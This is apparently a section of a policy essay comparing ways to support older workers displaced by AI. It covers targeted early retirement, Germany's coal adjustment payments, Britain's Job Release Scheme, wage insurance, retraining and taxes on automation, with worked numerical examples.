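People in poor health have the most trouble working until a later age. Serrano-Alarcón (2023), in *Health and labor market effects of an unanticipated rise in retirement age*, warns that a higher retirement age may keep them in jobs that make their health worse. More sick leave, injuries and claims for other benefits could then offset part of what the state saves on pensions. A pension at 60 would help such people, but not those who become too ill to work at 55. It would also give the same extra years of pension to healthy people who could easily have stayed in their jobs.

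## Targeted early retirement and its alternatives

A government that offers everyone a pension at 60 pays many healthy people to leave good jobs and does nothing for someone who loses a job at 57. Narrower eligibility rules can send more of the money to people who need it, but they are harder to apply, and workers and employers have more reason to get around them.

### Deciding who qualifies

Age is the simplest condition to check because officials already know everyone's date of birth, but it is a poor guide to need. For example, nearly everyone who qualified by age and contributions for Quota 100, Italy's early retirement scheme, was still working.

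Limiting support to a list of occupations could target it better. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) count 37.1 million Americans in jobs highly exposed to AI. About 26.5 million are in jobs where workers could, on average, manage a move to other work. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative staff, have little capacity to adapt because of low savings, advanced age, few local openings or narrow skills. If every exposed worker received the same payment, only about a sixth of the money would reach this group. A shorter list of occupations would reach it more cheaply, but would still include secretaries with large savings and exclude people in other jobs who have no savings. Women make up 86% of the 6.1 million, so a scheme modelled on help for miners could easily leave them out.

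Targeting by region suits areas where a mine or factory has closed and many people compete for the few remaining local jobs. Austria, for example, gave older unemployed people in selected regions up to four years of benefits. Targeting by region suits job losses from AI less well, because office jobs are spread across the country.

The most precise condition for early retirement would be proof that the worker lost the job to automation. The nearest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) examines it as a guide for AI. Workers had to petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. Few people got help through TAA. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that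 when Chinese imports rose by $1,000 per worker in an American commuting zone, government transfers there rose by about $58 a person, of which TAA accounted for 23 cents. Most of the rest came from general programmes such as medical, disability and retirement benefits.

Proving that AI caused a job loss would be harder still. Suppose an insurer cuts 10 of its 50 claims staff in a year when it buys AI software and also loses customers. Without the software, it would have cut four. Nobody can say which six people AI displaced, and if workers displaced by AI qualify for a better benefit, the insurer and all ten employees have a reason to blame the software. The rule would also miss people who lose their jobs because their employer's client switches to AI.

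Some politicians still want to target aid at workers displaced by AI. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Senator Ron Wyden is working on a bill to give income support to those who retrain. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance instead. For older workers, the rule Finland used is probably more practical. It covered anyone above a certain age who lost a job after a long enough career, whatever the cause. Such a rule would also cover some people whom AI did not displace, but a 61-year-old who loses a job in a recession needs an income just as much.

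### Permanent or temporary help

A permanent early pension gives people time to plan but gives a 50-year-old less reason to retrain. A temporary one limits the cost if AI turns out to destroy few jobs. But people just outside the eligibility dates may resent it, as Italians who narrowly missed Quota 100 did.

A government could also tie the help to the state of the labour market. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, recommends insurance and job-search help if AI raises unemployment only briefly, and an income guarantee if unemployment is high and lasting. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, Anthropic's policy framework proposes wage insurance, training grants and capital accounts while unemployment stays near 5%, longer unemployment insurance if it reaches 10%, and new ways to redistribute income if it exceeds historical peaks.

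The unemployment rate would be a bad trigger for an early-retirement scheme, because retirement lowers the rate even when employers leave most of the vacated jobs empty. The scheme could then switch off while employment was still falling. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a safer measure, because it doesn't count the older people who retire.

### Germany's payments to coal workers

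Germany's coal phase-out law of 2020 lets people who lose a job in a lignite mine or a coal power station at 58 or older draw an adjustment payment for up to five years, until they qualify for a pension. The state can also make up for the reduction in their pension if they claim it early. The reduction is 0.3% for each month before the normal pension age, so someone who claims at 63 instead of 67 would otherwise lose 14.4%, or €144 a month for life on a pension of €1,000. Taxpayers fund the payments, for which the law allows up to about €4.8 billion by 2048.

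The state had been making similar payments to hard-coal miners since the early 1970s. Underground miners could leave as early as 50 because their work was so hard on the body. The last hard-coal mine closed in December 2018, after the industry had shrunk for decades without compulsory redundancies. That was a success, though it took large subsidies to keep mines open while their workers aged.

Coal is an unusually easy case for targeted early retirement because the law sets the closing dates, there are few employers, and an official can tell from a staff list who worked at a closing site. An accountancy firm that adopts AI stays open and loses a few posts at a time, some by not replacing people who leave. The German scheme is also meant only to support displaced workers until they retire. It doesn't aim to open jobs for the young, since the jobs disappear with the mines.

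### Schemes that require a replacement

Britain tried to guarantee that early retirement would open jobs. Under the Job Release Scheme, which ran from 1977 to 1988, older workers could leave before the state pension age and draw a weekly allowance until they reached it. At first women could join at 59 and men at 64, and at times the government lowered the men's age to 62. The employer had to recruit an unemployed person, though not necessarily for the same post. A firm could promote somebody into the retiree's job and hire a school leaver for a junior one.

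This condition can help even if it doesn't persuade any employer to hire. Suppose 100 employers each have one older worker who wants to leave, and 47 of them would refill the job. Under an open scheme, all 100 workers leave, 47 people get jobs and 53 jobs disappear. If the state pays only when the employer hires, the 47 employers take part and the other 53 workers stay. Still, 47 unemployed people find work, but no jobs disappear and the state pays for 47 early retirements instead of 100. The condition creates extra openings only if it persuades some of the other 53 employers to hire.

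The effect is also brief. A man who leaves at 64 would have retired at 65 anyway, so his job opens up only a year early. James Banks, Richard Blundell, Antoine Bozio and Carl Emmerson studied British employment over several decades, including the years of the scheme, and found no evidence that older workers crowd out younger ones in the long run. A small effect from one scheme could easily go unnoticed in their national data, but their findings give no reason to expect a large one.

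A replacement condition does little about automation. It excludes people who have already lost their jobs and employees of firms that plan to automate the vacant post, so the only firms that take part are those that still need a person to do the work.

Spain applies the same idea to partial retirement. Under rules in force since April 2025, employees with long careers can partially retire up to three years before their normal retirement age. They can cut their hours by up to three quarters and draw a matching part of their pension. The limit is lower in the first year for those who start more than two years early. The employer must give a permanent, full-time "relief contract" to someone who was unemployed or on a temporary contract with the firm, and keep the post filled for at least two years after the older worker fully retires.

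If a 64-year-old cuts her hours by three quarters and the firm hires a full-time recruit on a relief contract, she can train the recruit. This may prevent the loss of know-how that discouraged German firms from investing after 2014. But the employer normally pays social contributions as if she still worked full time, so it pays two full sets of contributions for one and a quarter jobs. If the recruit was already one of the firm's temporary staff, the contract gives that person more security but doesn't reduce unemployment.

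Whether partial retirement reduces the supply of labour depends on what people would otherwise have done. Someone who works half time for the last two years before the normal retirement age does one year less work than a colleague who stays full time, but one year more than one who retires two years early. Prioschi and Somavilla, in *Incentives to postpone retirement and keep the most experienced in the company*, describe Spain's partial retirement option as one of several ways to keep experienced people at work for longer. The clearest result so far is that losing access to early retirement hardly raised deaths among Spaniards who could still retire partially.

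Italy had less success with a part-time option between 2016 and 2018. Private-sector employees near the pension age could agree with their employer to cut their hours by 40% to 60%. They kept full pension rights and received the contributions on the hours they gave up as tax-free pay. Prioschi and Somavilla report that few people used the option, even though it did not oblige the employer to hire anyone. A later bill proposed a "generational relay" for 2026 and 2027, which would let a firm hire a young worker at reduced cost if it moved an older one to part-time hours. The subsidy may attract more firms, including some that would have hired the young worker without it.

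### Making employers pay for dismissals

A bridge benefit encourages employers to dismiss the people it covers. Suppose a firm could save €10,000 a year by replacing a 60-year-old worker with software, or €50,000 by the time the worker reaches 65. If the worker finds no other job and draws €15,000 a year in benefits until then, the state pays €75,000 so that the firm can save €50,000.

The state can charge the firm part of that cost. The firm still dismisses the worker if the charge is 60% (€45,000), but keeps the worker if it is 80% (€60,000). If the software saved €20,000 a year, the firm would automate even at the higher charge, and the state would cover the remaining €15,000. A charge close to the full cost therefore prevents dismissals that save the employer little but allows those that save it more.

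Actual charges are often lower, as they were for Finland's smaller firms. In the United States, employers' contributions to unemployment insurance rise after layoffs, but AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that caps on the increases let firms with many layoffs avoid part of the cost. A firm that goes bankrupt pays nothing, and freelancers often have no employer to charge.

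Charges can also hurt older people who are looking for work. From 1987, French employers that dismissed people aged 55 or over had to pay a tax to the unemployment insurance fund. This gave employers a good reason not to hire a 54-year-old, since they might later have to pay the tax. In 1992, the government extended the tax to dismissals from the age of 50, but exempted workers hired after they turned 50. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Béatrice Sédillot found that unemployed people over 50 then became more likely to find work, compared with people just under 50. A charge should therefore apply to dismissals of long-serving staff and exempt anyone hired late in their career.

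### Wage insurance

All the schemes so far pay older people to work less. Wage insurance pays them to take another job, even at lower pay:

yearly payment = replacement rate × (old wage − new wage)

The American version, which was part of TAA, covered people aged 50 and over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. The insurance employee in an earlier example, who lost a $60,000 job and could find only a $48,000 one, would qualify for $6,000 a year. She would reach the limit after 20 months and then have only her salary.

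Litan's *Wage insurance* (2016) presented the policy as one that both American parties could support. According to a Brookings (2016) summary, he reasoned that many laid-off workers will never find a job that pays as well as their old one, and that a supplement gets them back to work quickly while reducing their loss of income. He considered it inexpensive because it goes only to people who have taken a pay cut.

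The best evidence comes from Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, who compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the minimum age for the American scheme. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job soon afterwards and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The extra tax revenue and lower benefit payments covered the scheme's cost.

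A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a worker took home €24,000 a year in her old job, would draw €15,000 a year in unemployment benefit, and could take home €18,000 in a new job after paying €12,000 in tax. Wage insurance that replaces half of her lost take-home pay costs €3,000 a year, or €6,000 over two years. Each month that she works instead of drawing benefit improves the budget by €2,250 in saved benefit and added tax. The insurance therefore pays for itself if it shortens the average claimant's unemployment by about 2.7 months.

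The table compares wage insurance with earlier retirement for the same worker, who loses her job at 60 and could draw a pension of €20,000 immediately or €25,000 from 65.

| Option | Her income from 60 to 65 | Yearly pension from 65 | Cost to the state from 60 to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge benefit | €75,000 | €25,000 | €75,000 |
| Early pension | €100,000 | €20,000 | €100,000 |
| New job with wage insurance | €96,000 | €25,000 | −€54,000 |

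On these figures, the new job is better for both her and the state, if she can get one. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone no employer will hire. The American results are for people around 50, and a worker of 62 may get far fewer job offers. The results also do not show whether claimants took jobs that other unemployed people would otherwise have got. If they did, the state would save less.

In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026), Litan proposed a new scheme to protect workers from disruption caused by AI and estimated its cost. Whether such insurance is affordable depends heavily on how many claimants would have found work just as quickly without it. If the payment in the example changed nobody's behaviour, it would simply cost €6,000 a person.

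Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about how fast and how widely AI will displace workers does not justify waiting to help them. This is a better argument for general insurance than for a lower pension age. If few people lose their jobs, few will claim the insurance, but many would claim an earlier pension even if AI displaced nobody.

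### Retraining, moving and public jobs

Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls skills the most powerful defence against technological disruption. Older workers can acquire them. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that a year of community college raised the long-run earnings of displaced workers aged 35 and over in Washington State by about 8% for men and 10% for women. These gains were similar to other estimates of the returns to schooling in general.

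For a man who could otherwise earn $48,000 a year and will retire at 65, an 8% raise has a present value of about $59,000 at age 35 but only $16,600 at 60, at the 5% interest rate used earlier. Even if tuition is free, giving up a year's pay to study therefore makes sense only at the younger age.

Retraining also often fails to lead to the intended job. Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37% of the people who received training through TAA found a job in the occupation they had trained for. Some of the others may have found better work, but a worker five years from retirement has little time to train again after choosing the wrong occupation.

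Training places may also run short. In Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, the number of people who complete their move to new work each year is

completions = *Z* × (1 − e^(−*ρU*/*Z*))

where *Z* is the most that the system can handle in a year, *U* is the number of displaced people in it, and *ρ* is the rate at which each person would finish if there were no queue. Suppose *Z* is 100 and *ρ* is 1, so that people need a year on average without a queue. With 300 people in the system, about 95 finish each year, and the average wait is more than three years.

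The queue for training is a reason for early retirement that doesn't depend on vacated jobs. If ten of the 300 people are close to pension age and retire, completed moves fall only from 95.0 to 94.5 a year. The remaining 290 would have completed 91.9 at the old rate, so they gain about 2.6 a year. Early retirement for people who have little to gain from a course can therefore help younger displaced workers find new jobs sooner, but this benefit disappears if the government can add enough training places.

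There is less evidence on help with moving. TAA covered 90% of the cost of a move for work, plus a lump sum of up to $1,250. That is little help to a homeowner whose house has lost value because the local factory automated. Meyers and Besanko quote Brookings researchers who want the government to do more for people willing to move.

Edwards (2026) suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits, for example with the census or in an expanded AmeriCorps, the American national service programme. That might suit an older person who wants to keep working but cannot find an employer. Edwards sees health insurance as the main obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed in the United States, because people who lose a job often also lose their employer's contribution to their cover. Americans who retired at 60 would face the same problem, five years before most of them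 qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. If they had to buy private cover, an early pension could be worth much less than it seemed.

### Slowing automation itself

A government could also try to slow displacement so that fewer people need any of these schemes. Levy Yeyati compares two transitions in which AI eventually takes over the same amount of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in one, and 4.4 years in the other. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% in the slower transition and 26% in the faster one, because long queues and lower wages make it less worthwhile to stay.

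The faster transition also delivers the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati estimates that the extra speed improves welfare only if the remaining gain in labour productivity at full adoption is at least 7.2%, and raises market output only if that gain is at least 12%. The welfare threshold is lower because the welfare measure includes some value for the time of people who stop working. The model probably overstates the loss when an older worker leaves, because it does not follow people as they age and assigns every departure the same average future earnings.

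Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason to slow automation even if a government does not care about inequality. Displaced workers often expect their income to recover once they find new work, but cannot borrow against it. Suppose a machine lowers total income by €10,000 this year, while people are changing jobs, and raises it by €11,000 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, next year's gain is worth about €10,500 today, so the firm buys the machine. But a displaced worker who is short of money may value a euro next year at 80 cents today, which makes the gain worth €8,800, less than the €10,000 loss.

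In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the American economy, the best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% over ten years, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, the transition takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%.

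Direct payments could do the same for displaced workers, but Beraja and Zorzi calculate that they would cost about $19,000 per automated worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. The total is large partly because the model treats more than half of the 1980 workforce as automated. A supplement only for displaced people over 55 would cost far less. Beraja and Zorzi also suggest severance pay or higher payroll taxes for firms that automate, much like the charges on dismissals.

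Their argument applies least to workers who have no prospect of a new career. Someone who expects a permanently low income has no reason to borrow, and in the model the borrowing limit stops mattering when workers cannot change occupation at all. These workers still lose, but the case for helping them rests on fairness. A 60-year-old with no job and a good pension due at 65 is a partial exception, because that person would gladly borrow against the pension. A bridge benefit or a reduced early pension serves roughly the same purpose as such a loan.

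Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning argue for a robot tax on grounds of fairness. They derive a formula for the best tax from how robots affect wages at different income levels, which gives a rate of between 1% and 3.7% for the United States. The rate may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. Beraja and Zorzi point out that workers in this theory change jobs immediately, so the theory does not distinguish a 61-year-old who cannot retrain from a 30-year-old on the same pay. Such a small tax would also leave most automation in place, and most displaced workers would still need help.

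*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another reason to combine policies. In the paper, firms automate too much because none of them takes account of the income that displaced workers lose. That loss shrinks as the workers recover more of their old wages through new jobs or transfers. The worker in the wage-insurance example would recover 75% of her take-home pay from the new job alone. The insurance would raise that to 87.5%, halving her loss. An early pension would bring her to 83%. Better support for displaced workers therefore weakens the case for taxing the machines, though someone has to pay for that support.

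The tax system may already push firms too far towards automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) calculate that modest changes to American taxes on labour and capital could raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%. If the government cannot adopt the best possible taxes, an additional tax on automation would improve efficiency by discouraging "so-so" automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity little. Lower taxes on wages would also help older workers by making them cheaper to keep.

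Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles come closest to the question of retirement. In their model, young people choose an occupation and cannot change it later. A robot tax is worthwhile while people already trained for routine jobs are still working, because it protects their wages. Once they have retired, the best tax is zero, since later workers could take robots into account when choosing an occupation. If the routine workers could draw a pension earlier, the government could presumably drop the tax sooner, which makes the two policies partial substitutes. This argument depends on young people knowing which occupations are safe. If AI keeps automating more occupations, there will always be another group of people who trained for the wrong job, and some of them will be far too young to retire.
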